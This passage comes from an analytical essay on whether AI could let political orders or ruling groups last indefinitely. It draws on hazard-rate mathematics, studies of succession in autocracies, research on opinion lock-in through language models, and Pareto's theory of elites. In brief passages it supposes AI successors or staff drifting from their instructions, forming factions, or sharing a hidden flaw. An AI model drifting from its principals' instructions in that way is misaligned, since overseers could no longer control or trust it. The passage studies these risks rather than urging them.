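Machines that solved the first three problems would remove three quarters of the hazard and quadruple the average duration to 100 years, which is still less than the average for past empires. Each solution removes the same amount of hazard, but the first adds 8 years, the second 17 and the third 50. The number of years that solving succession would add therefore depends on what else threatens the order.

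The formula can also convert a chance of survival into an annual hazard. In 2018, 80,000 Hours reported Caplan's view that if Stalin had succeeded in his attempts to become immortal, there would be an 80 per cent chance that he still ruled Russia. Stalin had died 65 years earlier, so this implies an average hazard of about 0.34 per cent a year from coups, wars and all other causes except ageing. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagreed with Caplan. If those hazards had instead totalled 4 per cent a year, Stalin's chance would be about 7 per cent.

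### What a million years would require

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an order needs a constant risk of collapse of about 7 in 10 million per year (0.69 divided by a million). In the example, rulers who had already dealt with succession, splits and refusal would still have to reduce the remaining annual risk of 1 per cent by a factor of more than 14,000.

Natural causes alone might end humanity within a million years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000. If the risk were as high as that limit, humanity would have a 32 per cent chance of surviving a million years, even without wars or dangerous inventions. The true risk may be far lower, and an order run by machines might outlast humanity.

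Making every danger somewhat rarer is unlikely to produce such a small hazard, but layers of protection could. If an order fell only when three independent safeguards failed in the same year, and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, its yearly hazard would be one in a million. But if a single flaw could disable all three, and had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, the order would last about a thousand years on average. An institution whose guards, judges and inspectors were all copies of one AI system would be exposed to such a flaw.

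### Lasting for ever

A political order that faces a constant annual risk of collapse, however small, is certain to collapse eventually. It has some chance of lasting forever only if its annual risks, added up over all future years, come to a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this condition for human extinction, but the same formula applies to political orders.

Suppose the hazard of collapse starts at 4 per cent a year and halves about every 35 years, following h(t) = 0.04e^(−t/50). The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.04 × 50 = 2, so the chance that the outcome never ends is e^(−2), or about 13.5 per cent. Medical statisticians use the same curve for diseases from which some patients are permanently cured. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) gives the general rule that a hazard of αe^(−βt) leaves a "cured" share of e^(−α/β).

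A falling hazard gives the order a chance of lasting for ever only if it falls fast enough. A hazard of 0.04/(1 + t/50) would fall towards zero, but the cumulative hazard would still grow without limit. The order's chance of survival would be 11 per cent after a century and 0.2 per cent after a thousand years, and would eventually approach zero. Squaring the denominator makes the cumulative hazard finite again, and the chance of lasting for ever returns to 13.5 per cent.

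Under MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", from Forethought's essay, leaders may or may not have a chance of keeping power forever, depending on how fast their risk of losing it falls. If each period of security is twice as long as the last but still carries a 10 per cent risk, the yearly risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent them from eventually losing power. If the risk per period also halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

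Expected duration is misleading in such cases. With the hazard that fades from 4 per cent, half of all orders end within about 21 years, only slightly longer than the 17 years it would take at a constant 4 per cent. But the average duration is infinite because some orders never end. An order that reaches its hundredth year has a 76 per cent chance of lasting for ever, since most of the danger has passed.

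Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the danger depends on the level of technology, moving faster along a fixed technological path reduces the cumulative hazard, provided it is finite, because a society spends less time at each dangerous level. If the hazard in the example faded twice as fast, the chance of lasting for ever would rise from 13.5 to 37 per cent. A government that froze technology after 50 years would keep a hazard of about 1.5 per cent a year, so it would eventually collapse, after another 68 years on average. Stagnation, which Finnveden and colleagues suggest a dominant institution could use to preserve its order, would therefore work only if the institution had already removed nearly every danger.

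Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that speed can also do harm if dangerous technologies arrive sooner and safeguards don't. They argue that safety may improve as societies get richer, because richer societies lose less by giving up consumption and have more to protect. A rich regime might likewise spend more on its own security, but that helps only if the spending can buy protection against the remaining dangers.

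### When one cause leads to another

The sum of the hazards from each cause gives the rate at which orders end. Using that sum to predict what would happen without one cause, by subtracting its hazard, assumes that removing the cause leaves the others unchanged.

Succession crises can trigger splits in the elite. If half of the 1 per cent hazard from splits came from struggles that began when a ruler died, immortal rulers would remove 1.5 percentage points of hazard instead of 1, and the average duration would rise to 40 years instead of 33. The gain would be smaller if succession crises shared an underlying cause, such as bankruptcy, with other kinds of collapse. If half of the regimes that fell in succession crises were bankrupt and would have fallen within months anyway, immortal rulers would remove only about 0.5 points, and the average would rise to 29 years.

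We cannot determine from records of past collapses which of these adjustments to make. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves that for any record of deaths by cause, some set of independent risks would produce the same record. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors eliminated one disease.

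In his example, animals face two risks that interact. If the second risk disappeared, 37 per cent would survive to age 10. An analyst who had perfect records but assumed the risks were independent would predict 13.5 per cent if the interaction was weak, and about 0.2 per cent if it was strong. Historians could similarly agree on when and how every regime fell and still disagree about how long the same regimes would have lasted with immortal rulers. To settle that, they would need to know how the causes of collapse affected one another.

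A cause can also look harmless because another usually acts first. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, reanalysed the records of 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. Patients over 30 more often died before they could relapse, so a model that ignored other causes of death made them appear slightly more likely to be cured of relapse. Mass strikes might likewise seem a minor threat to military regimes if rival officers usually overthrow those regimes first. A machine army that ended coups would give strikers more time to bring the regimes down.

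### Dangers that AI would add

AI could also create new ways for an order to end. Hackers might take over its police, its AI systems might share a hidden flaw, or the few engineers who could alter them might seize power. If these dangers added 1 per cent a year to the risk of collapse, the order with three causes removed would last 50 years on average instead of 100. At 3 per cent, the average would return to 25 years, and AI would have changed only how orders end.

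Some new dangers might occur only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of being in a dangerous state from the risk of moving to a new technology. In one model of this transition risk, each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette, so developing technologies faster brings the danger sooner but doesn't change its size.

A small danger that never goes away does much more to rule out permanence than a one-off danger. Suppose rulers face a 20 per cent chance of losing everything when they hand their army to machines. In the example with a fading hazard, this would reduce their chance of lasting for ever from 13.5 to about 11 per cent. A permanent extra hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would reduce it to zero. But it would reduce their chance of surviving the next 50 years by only about a twentieth, so rulers who cared only about that period would much prefer it to the one-off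 danger.

### Not knowing the hazard rate

All of these examples assume known rates. Uncertainty about the rate makes very long durations more likely than the average rate suggests. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a hazard that is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum K. Averaged over these possibilities, the chance of survival is

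S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

If K is 8 per cent a year, the average hazard is 4 per cent, as in the first example. But the chance of lasting a century is 12.5 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 80 instead of practically zero. In this model the fragile orders fall first, as may have happened with premodern states, but no order grows sturdier with age.

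Ord notes that the effect depends on the possibility that the hazard is very close to zero. If we knew that some danger of at least 0.1 per cent a year could never be removed, an order's chance of lasting ten thousand years would drop from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 17 million. The chance of lasting that long therefore depends almost entirely on this possibility, and hardly at all on the typical hazard.

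The expected duration can depend on a few exceptions in the same way. If 99 of every 100 orders founded with AI had a yearly hazard of 4 per cent, and the other had reduced it to one in a million, half of the orders would fall within 18 years, but the average duration would be about 10,000 years. Of the orders still standing after two centuries, 97 per cent would be those with the lower hazard. Someone who studied a few dozen orders might easily miss the exception and estimate an average of 25 years.

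A long calm isn't proof of a low hazard either. Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 cases in which the hazard rose and fell in waves and everyone would eventually have the event. When they stopped observing during a lull, standard tests gave strong evidence that over half would never have it. When they continued until the next lull, the estimate fell to about a quarter. Similarly, a regime may have survived a quiet century only because the hazard was temporarily low.

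One could try to predict how much longer an order will last from its age alone, using a rule proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Under this rule, anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the rule overstates how long human institutions are likely to last. For example, under the rule the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, had a 1 in 20 chance of publishing for more than another 2,337 years.

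Repeated trials would be better evidence, and researchers can run them on AI systems. Ord first found that a constant hazard described AI agents' failures on long tasks well, then concluded in 2026 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the same pattern, and proposes running the same agent on the same task many times to test whether the hazard really falls. Nobody can rerun the history of the Soviet Union, but the designers of an AI-staffed institution could run copies of it through simulated history. To be 95 per cent confident that its yearly hazard was below 7 in 10 million, they would need about 4.3 million simulated years without a collapse. The simulations would also have to include dangers that the designers had not thought of.

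## Whether outcomes would survive the death of rulers and generations

Succession caused a quarter of the danger in the invented example of an order that lasts 25 years. Records of what happened after rulers died suggest that its share is much smaller in modern autocracies. Succession was a greater danger to the kings of medieval and early modern Europe, whose deaths often set off civil wars and wars between states, according to OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022).

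### The heir as a rival

When a ruler names an heir, the heir gains a motive for a coup and time to gather support for one. If the ruler names nobody, followers don't know who will reward their loyalty later, so they prepare for a struggle. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call these the crown-prince problem and the coordination problem.

Most autocrats put off naming an heir, and a recent case described in *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) shows why. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but continued to chair the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of Nazarbayev's powerful allies.

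Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Where the throne passed to the ruler's next brother instead, the heir was often nearly as old as the ruler and might not outlive him. Elective monarchies had no fixed heir. Kokkonen and Sundell compared 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if rivals at home murdered them, forced them out or killed them in a civil war.

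| Who inherited | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whomever the elite elected | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Next brother | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell also compared different periods within the same states, in case only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, which would make these figures misleading. The risk of deposition was still about two thirds lower under primogeniture than under election, but this comparison relies on only the 12 states that changed their succession rule. In a sample of 27 monarchies, primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars at succession, according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*.

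A ruler who never died would upset this bargain. An heir may wait twenty years for a throne but has no reason to wait for one that will never fall vacant, so ambitious people could gain power only through a coup. But an ageless ruler could also promise to reward supporters indefinitely. Kokkonen and Sundell found some evidence that such promises matter. Monarchs who came to the throne young were less likely to lose it, although this result disappeared when the researchers used another historian's list of depositions.

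### What happens when autocrats die

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) concluded in *When Dictators Die* that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to political change. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, reports that 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When autocrats left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43 per cent of regimes survived one year and 32 per cent survived five.

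The contrast with revolts makes a ruler's death look more harmless than it is. People who launch a revolt are often trying to end the regime, so it is unsurprising that many regimes end with one. A more useful comparison is between the year after a death and quieter years. About 13 per cent of the regimes fell within a year of the death, but only about 3 per cent of the survivors fell per year over the next four years. A ruler's death may therefore raise the risk that the regime falls by about ten percentage points for a short time.

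Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the high survival rate to the people who chose to support the ruler until the end, because they risk losing their own privileges if they fight over the succession. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed smoothly to the prime minister, although the constitution gave it to the chairman of the Senate. Regimes without a strong party or military to manage the succession are more fragile. About 22 per cent of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of those with stronger institutions.

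Assassinations seem to matter more. Assassins often strike during crises, so simply comparing countries with and without assassinations would confuse the effects of the death with those of the crisis. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) instead compares successful attempts with failed ones, since luck largely decides whether a bullet or bomb kills its target. In 1939, for example, Hitler survived a bomb in a Munich beer hall because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he left early to catch a train.

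Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison used only the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon. An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if its leader died than if the leader survived. The difference was 19 points after ten years but considerably smaller after twenty. The assassination of democratic leaders made no difference to their countries' institutions.

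Part of the gap might exist because autocrats who survive an attempt become more repressive. Jones and Olken attributed most of the gap to the deaths, but they considered their attempt to separate the two effects more speculative than the rest of their analysis.

The results of Jones and Olken are compatible with those of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. Jones and Olken found that natural and accidental deaths had much smaller effects than assassinations, and only in the most extreme autocracies. An old ruler's illness gives the elite time to agree on a replacement, and rulers who last long enough to die in office tend to have secure regimes. An assassin gives no warning and often strikes when the regime is already in trouble.

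### How much longer regimes would last

If 13 per cent of the 79 natural deaths were followed by a collapse within a year, about ten regimes fell after a ruler's death. The 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded between 1946 and 2010 spent a total of roughly 4,600 years in power. Even if the deaths caused all ten collapses, they account for a risk of falling of about 0.2 per cent a year. If such regimes last 20 years on average, their total risk is 5 per cent a year, and removing 0.2 points of it would add less than one year to their average time in power. Counting every collapse within five years of a death would raise the gain to just under two years.

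Making rulers immortal would do little by itself to make ordinary dictatorships permanent. But natural deaths have ended few regimes partly because something else usually removed the ruler or the regime first. Suppose AI eliminated those other dangers, so that each ruler governed for 25 years and then died. If 6 per cent of deaths brought down the regime, as in dictatorships with stronger institutions, regimes would last about 400 years on average. At the 22 per cent found in highly personal dictatorships, they would last about 110 years. To last a million years on average, regimes would also have to solve succession, so that no more than one death in 40,000 ended the regime.

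Individual rulers would gain more from not aging than their regimes would. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied autocrats who held power for at least twenty years and were in office after the Cold War. They found that 31 per cent died in office, more than left in any other way. Protests removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. Among highly personalist rulers aged 65 or over, half died in office. Many of these rulers would presumably have ruled for much longer if they had not aged. They might also have become easier to overthrow, since long-serving rulers surround themselves with flatterers, lose touch with the public and make mistakes.

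A regime can also survive its ruler's death but change its aims. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao died (Caplan, Econlib, 2005). The party stayed in power in both countries, so both would count as continuity in a study of regime survival. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, especially one who had ruled for twenty years or more. Some of this easing may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. Still, preventing a ruler's death would probably do more to preserve the ruler's policies than to preserve the regime.

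### AI systems as successors

A ruler who could not avoid death might leave power to an AI system. If designers could build one that carried out the ruler's wishes and did not seek power for itself, it would ease the crown-prince problem, because it would have no incentive to hasten the ruler's death. It would also ease the coordination problem, because officials would know the successor in advance. However, such a system might not keep to its instructions over centuries.

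Copies of the ruler might make worse heirs. If the copies of Stalin that MacAskill imagines in the Forethought essay cared only that Stalin's policies continued, they might cooperate well. But if each inherited his wish to be the one in charge, Stalin would have surrounded himself with equally ambitious rivals of the same age. The medieval monarchies that produced many heirs close to the ruler's age deposed their rulers most often.

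A ruler could try to prevent a coup by keeping an AI successor switched off until the ruler died, so that it could not build up a following before then. But the people with access to the switch would gain a great deal of power. They could delay turning the system on, alter it or announce that it had failed. Lenin advised in his last writings that Stalin be removed as general secretary, but after Lenin died in 1924, the party's leaders kept Stalin in the post and did not publish the advice. Officials would likewise ignore or suppress a dead ruler's instructions delivered by an AI system unless the system also controlled enough force, or had enough willing supporters, to make them obey.

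### When a population replaces itself

A society's values can change even if no adult changes their mind, because young people with different views gradually replace the old. This process, which sociologists call cohort replacement, matters most if people form their views early in life and then keep them. The main alternative is that adults keep revising their views in response to new information and experience.

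In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether people change their views for good or waver around settled ones. They used the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. If people change for good, their answers from two years ago should predict their current answers better than those from four years ago. If they waver around a settled view, both should predict about equally well. Across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from 2006 to 2014, they found a complicated pattern that fitted settled views somewhat better.

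*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and allows for both early influences and later change. It notes growing evidence that people's attitudes shift after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers have disagreed partly because they asked whether adults change instead of how much.

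How much adults change their minds matters a great deal if people live much longer. Suppose that adults live for 60 years after turning 18, the population is stable and nobody ever changes their mind. An opinion that every new adult holds, and that no existing adult held, would become the majority view in 30 years. If adults lived for 600 years, it would take 300. But if each older adult also had a 1 per cent chance per year of adopting the new opinion for good, half of them would adopt it within 69 years, however long they lived. Researchers who followed them for only four years would find that about 4 per cent had changed their minds, and might reasonably describe their views as settled.

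Death can also make room for new ideas by removing influential people. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this by studying the fields of eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a living leader in the field.

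In the Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, longer lives could slow it even if most people remained open-minded, because the same judges, editors and professors might decide for centuries which ideas were considered. Fixed terms and compulsory retirement would reduce this problem, but the people with the power to introduce them would often have to give up their own positions.

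### AI that teaches the young

AI might slow the change in views between generations even if people do not live longer. If people form most of their views before adulthood, AI systems that teach children could pass on the opinions of whoever trained them. Human teachers retire, disagree with one another and sometimes depart from the curriculum, whereas one AI model could give the same lessons to every child in a country.

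Even without such a plan, people and AI might reinforce each other's existing opinions. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn them again from the users they have influenced. The paper predicts that this loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

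In their mathematical model, N − 1 people each collect noisy evidence about an unknown quantity. A language model combines their opinions and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly reflects what they themselves believed earlier, so they count that evidence twice. The language model then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the language model's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

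(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of an old opinion grows each time it passes through the loop. If the factor is 1.1, fifty rounds multiply the weight about 117 times, and new evidence can't outweigh it. If it is 0.9, fifty rounds reduce the weight to about 0.5 per cent of its original value, and the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the false belief persists if both weights are just above 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

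The belief also becomes permanent only if trust in the language model stays high. If people learned that the model was repeating their own opinions and discounted it enough, the old error would fade and new evidence would again affect what they believe. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions could also counteract the loop.

They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion on a question from an online debating forum. In every round, the agents consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions became less varied and ended near one extreme. For example, their views on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier were divided at first, averaging around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, but ended near 0.9. This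 is weak evidence about people, because the agents were language models told how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence about the topics.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over roughly a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop existed, they expected variety to start falling faster whenever a new model version, trained on more recent human data, replaced the old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements they could study.

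Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six tests pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They could not explain the drops. A new version may have been better at certain tasks, so people used it for a narrower range of things. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, and a year is too short to show whether a change will outlast a generation.

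None of this evidence is about children. The closest precedent for teaching the young a single set of values may be the Soviet Union, which controlled schools, youth organisations and the press for most of its history. Yet the reformers around Gorbachev had grown up under that system. Many of their teachers had private doubts, and people could see that daily life did not match the official account. An AI tutor could be free of such doubts and might notice and answer each child's objections, but it would still have to explain away any mismatch the child saw between daily life and what it taught.

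## Whether AI-staffed institutions would end the circulation of elites

The reformers around Gorbachev could act on their private doubts because the party had promoted them. It needed capable people to run its ministries, newspapers and research institutes, and it could not find enough of them among true believers or the children of its leaders. Gorbachev came from a peasant family. Several classic theories of politics hold that every ruling group needs such recruits, and that this need eventually changes the group or brings it down. If AI systems could do the recruits' work, a ruling group might safely stop admitting them.

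### Why ruling groups let outsiders in

In *Les systèmes socialistes*, the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto (1902) argued that aristocracies do not last. He used "aristocracy" for the people whose qualities, good or bad, bring them power in their society. He argued that war kills off military aristocracies, and that even in peace the quality of an aristocracy's members declines. It can survive only by constantly shedding weak members and taking in able people from below.

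Pareto thought that merely slowing this circulation was dangerous, because weak people accumulate in the ruling class and able people accumulate beneath it until a small shock can overturn the order. In a later passage that MacIntyre quotes in *The circulation of elites*, Pareto added that by then the rulers shrink from using force, while their challengers do not. Buying off the opposition's leaders helps for a while, but it brings in only people willing to abandon their principles for money. Jacobin's *Vilfredo Pareto’s Sociology of a Ruling Class in Decline* (2026) quotes his description of history as a "graveyard of aristocracies" and considers the present United States a good fit for his model.

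Elites that choose their members can decay, just as hereditary ones can. Pareto's example was the Catholic clergy, which he thought had declined badly between the ninth and eighteenth centuries. He blamed a loss of faith and competition for recruits. He reasoned that the share of able people in a population hardly changes, so when trade, industry and government offered them careers, the Church had to accept worse candidates.

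Gaetano Mosca, an Italian jurist, had published a similar theory in *The Ruling Class* (1896). He argued that a minority rules every society because a hundred people who act together can defeat a thousand who do not. Mosca put less weight than Pareto on the rulers' personal qualities. He thought a ruling class declines when the services it provides stop mattering, and people with newly valuable skills or wealth push their way in. The samurai fit this account better than Pareto's, since they lost their position to conscripts with rifles whether or not their own skills had declined.

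Robert Michels, a German sociologist, studied socialist parties and trade unions, which were supposed to have no elite, and concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy." *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, describes how some early English unions chose delegates by lot or in rotation. As the work became more complicated, unions needed trained delegates, and ordinary members could no longer easily check or replace them. Leaders became powerful because they were indispensable. Bismarck similarly got his way by repeatedly offering his resignation to Emperor William I, who could not run the government alone.

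Michels also noticed that salaried posts attracted the ablest workers, which left the rank and file with few people who could lead an opposition. The party helped to run a school for future officials in Berlin, but 40 of its 141 students in 1910–11 had to go back to manual labour, and such people tended to resent the party that had encouraged them. Serious threats to leaders usually came from a new group of leaders with a following of their own. He therefore expected oligarchy to last, although individual oligarchs were never quite safe.

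These theories are hard to test. *Pareto's theory of elites* (2016) criticises Pareto's version as circular. If the only evidence that an elite had decayed is that it fell, no historical case can count against the theory. Venice can be read as evidence for or against Pareto. It limited its Great Council to certain families from 1297 and stayed independent for another five centuries, which suggests that a closed elite can last. But it admitted 30 new families in 1381, after a war with Genoa, and later sold places to more than a hundred others, so a defender of Pareto can argue that the new families saved it.

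Pareto's own evidence of decay is also thin. In a footnote he reproduces figures from the Swedish scholar Pontus Fahlbeck on how long noble families lasted. Of every 1,000 families in the untitled nobility, 431 survived after a century and 230 after 225 years. Fahlbeck found that nobles had lower fertility than the rest of the population, but no more madness or alcoholism. Families can evidently vanish from an elite without their members becoming less able. The more secure part of the theory is that rulers need talent, that able people are born everywhere, and that rulers who turn them away leave them free to help somebody else.

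### How slowly families lose their position

Elite families lose their position more slowly than changes of government suggest. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), the economic historian Gregory Clark followed rare surnames that had once belonged mostly to rich or educated people. He measured how common these names remained among groups such as doctors and students at Oxford and Cambridge, and estimated that families keep roughly three quarters of their advantage or disadvantage from one generation to the next, in both medieval England and modern Sweden.

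Studies that compare parents' incomes with their children's find much faster change. Clark's explanation is that income is a noisy sign of a family's underlying status. A banker's daughter may become a poorly paid scholar and have rich children. Suppose that underlying status passes from one generation to the next with a correlation of b, and that a share θ of the variation in income reflects it. The correlation between incomes n generations apart is then

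θbⁿ

If b is 0.75 and θ is 0.5, the correlation between parents and children is 0.375, within the range that ordinary studies report. Raising 0.375 to the fifth power would give a correlation of 0.007 after five generations, but the formula gives 0.12.

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, summarise several objections to Clark's results. Raj Chetty and colleagues argued that distinctive surnames often mark ethnic groups, so Clark may have measured convergence between groups, which can be much slower than individual mobility. Later studies by Braun and Stuhler and by Vosters did not support some of Clark's predictions.

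Barone and Mocetti's own study uses a survey of household wealth and occupations that Florence carried out in 1427 for a new tax, and does not rely on rare surnames. They estimated the average earnings and wealth for each surname in the survey, then compared them with the city's tax records for 2011. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. The gap for property wealth was 12 per cent. Surnames common among lawyers, bankers, goldsmiths, or doctors and pharmacists in 1427 are also more common in the same occupation today.

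A shared surname does not prove descent, but the link became slightly stronger when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames, which are a better guide to ancestry. Their main estimate is an elasticity of 0.04, meaning that 1 per cent higher earnings in 1427 go with 0.04 per cent higher earnings in 2011. For that much advantage to survive about twenty generations, families would have had to keep about 85 per cent of it in each generation. If they had kept 50 per cent, about a millionth would remain. Barone and Mocetti suggest that fifteenth-century Florence had far less mobility than the modern city, so much of the persistence may date from the early centuries.

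A lead of 5 per cent is remarkable after so long, but it is too small to give anyone control of a city. Persistence may be much stronger among the very rich. Barone and Mocetti cite a study of Sweden, a country with high mobility overall, that found an elasticity of around 0.9 between generations at the extreme top.

Revolutionary China is a harder test, because its government tried to destroy the old elite's advantages. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020) digitised county records of land ownership and linked a modern household survey to the class labels that officials had given respondents' grandparents. They defined the old elite as landlords and rich peasants, about the top tenth of the rural population, whose households had owned six times as much land as others. The Communist Revolution eliminated this difference in land ownership, and during the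 Cultural Revolution the old elite's children received, if anything, less schooling than their peers.

By 2010 the grandchildren were earning 16 per cent more than people from other families. They had a 14.5 per cent chance of being in the top tenth of incomes, compared with 10 per cent in a society with no inherited advantage. The figure for the United States is 14.1 per cent. Alesina and colleagues think that parents passed on skills and a belief in hard work, and that clan networks survived. The differences in values and working habits were much stronger among grandchildren who lived with their parents, and absent among those whose parents had died early.

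The old elite had become prosperous again but had not regained power, since the Communist Party still governed and had excluded the vast majority of these families from its own elite. Both the Chinese and the Florentine findings are therefore better evidence about who gets recruited than about who is in charge. They also depend on an economy that rewards ability. A dispossessed landlord's grandson could become rich because employers and customers would pay for his skills. If AI made such skills nearly worthless, a family that lost its property might have no way to recover, and the effects of confiscation could last far longer than they did after Mao's.

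### A ministry with human staff and with AI staff

Imagine a finance ministry with 3,500 officials who each serve for 35 years, so it has to hire about 100 people a year. The ruling party would like to hire only its members' children, but too few of them can forecast tax revenue or draft a budget, so 60 of each year's recruits come from other families. After 35 years, outsiders hold 2,100 of the posts.

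Promotion gives some officials power. Their superiors can judge their work but can only guess at their beliefs. By their forties, the best officials run divisions, know how money is spent and have friends in other ministries. Half a dozen deputies eventually compete for the top job, each with followers who also expect to rise. If a minister blocks all the deputies, they may join a rival party and bring it their knowledge of the budget.

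The minister could appoint loyal mediocrities instead, as many rulers do. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modelled this as a choice between loyalty and competence. A competent adviser is more dangerous to employ because he is better at judging when a plot would succeed. But a ministry full of mediocrities collects less tax, and the able outsiders Pareto described accumulate elsewhere.

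Now suppose that AI systems do the forecasting, drafting and auditing, and the ministry keeps 35 human officials and hires one a year. It expands by running more copies of its AI model, and promotes a copy by changing its permissions. Unless their design is flawed, the copies have no protégés and do not resent being passed over. They might still drift from their instructions or form factions, but recruiting ambitious outsiders would not be the cause.

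The minister also no longer has to choose between loyalty and competence. The AI systems supply the competence, so all 35 officials can be relatives and old friends. A relative who knew little about budgets could run one tolerably well by approving sensible recommendations. AI would protect a ruling family less well from a member too vain to accept them, who could still do great damage.

Pareto's explanation for the decline of the clergy would not apply to AI-staffed institutions either. The Church suffered when business took its best candidates because the supply of able people was limited. A ministry whose best forecaster is an AI model would still have it after a bank acquired the same model. Similarly, an emperor with an AI system as capable as Bismarck could have let Bismarck resign.

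Governments have begun to use AI for parts of this work. In late 2024 the British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting and summarising. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. The decree that appointed the government made Rama responsible for creating and running it. A post that would normally give another politician influence and a chance to build a following came under the prime minister's own control. This example is small and partly a piece of publicity, but it shows how a leader could use AI to avoid appointing a potential rival.

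Some evidence also suggests that AI is replacing junior workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to workers in less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no measurable change in Danish workers' earnings or hours up to 2024. Both studies cover a period when AI systems were much weaker than today's, and neither is mainly about government.

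Even if institutions suddenly stopped recruiting junior staff, their upper ranks would take decades to empty. If a ministry stopped hiring 22-year-old graduates today, its youngest official would be 40 in eighteen years. People who had joined under the old system would go on competing for the top posts for most of their careers.

This long transition could be the most dangerous time for a ruling group. Suppose the ministry has automated its clerks but still needs 200 human engineers to keep the systems working. If its leaders think they no longer need outsiders and give senior posts only to relatives, the engineers will have a grievance and a skill that the ministry cannot replace. Pareto's warning about slowed circulation would apply fully to them. The leaders could safely close the elite to outsiders only after AI could also do the engineers' work.

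### Which ways up would close

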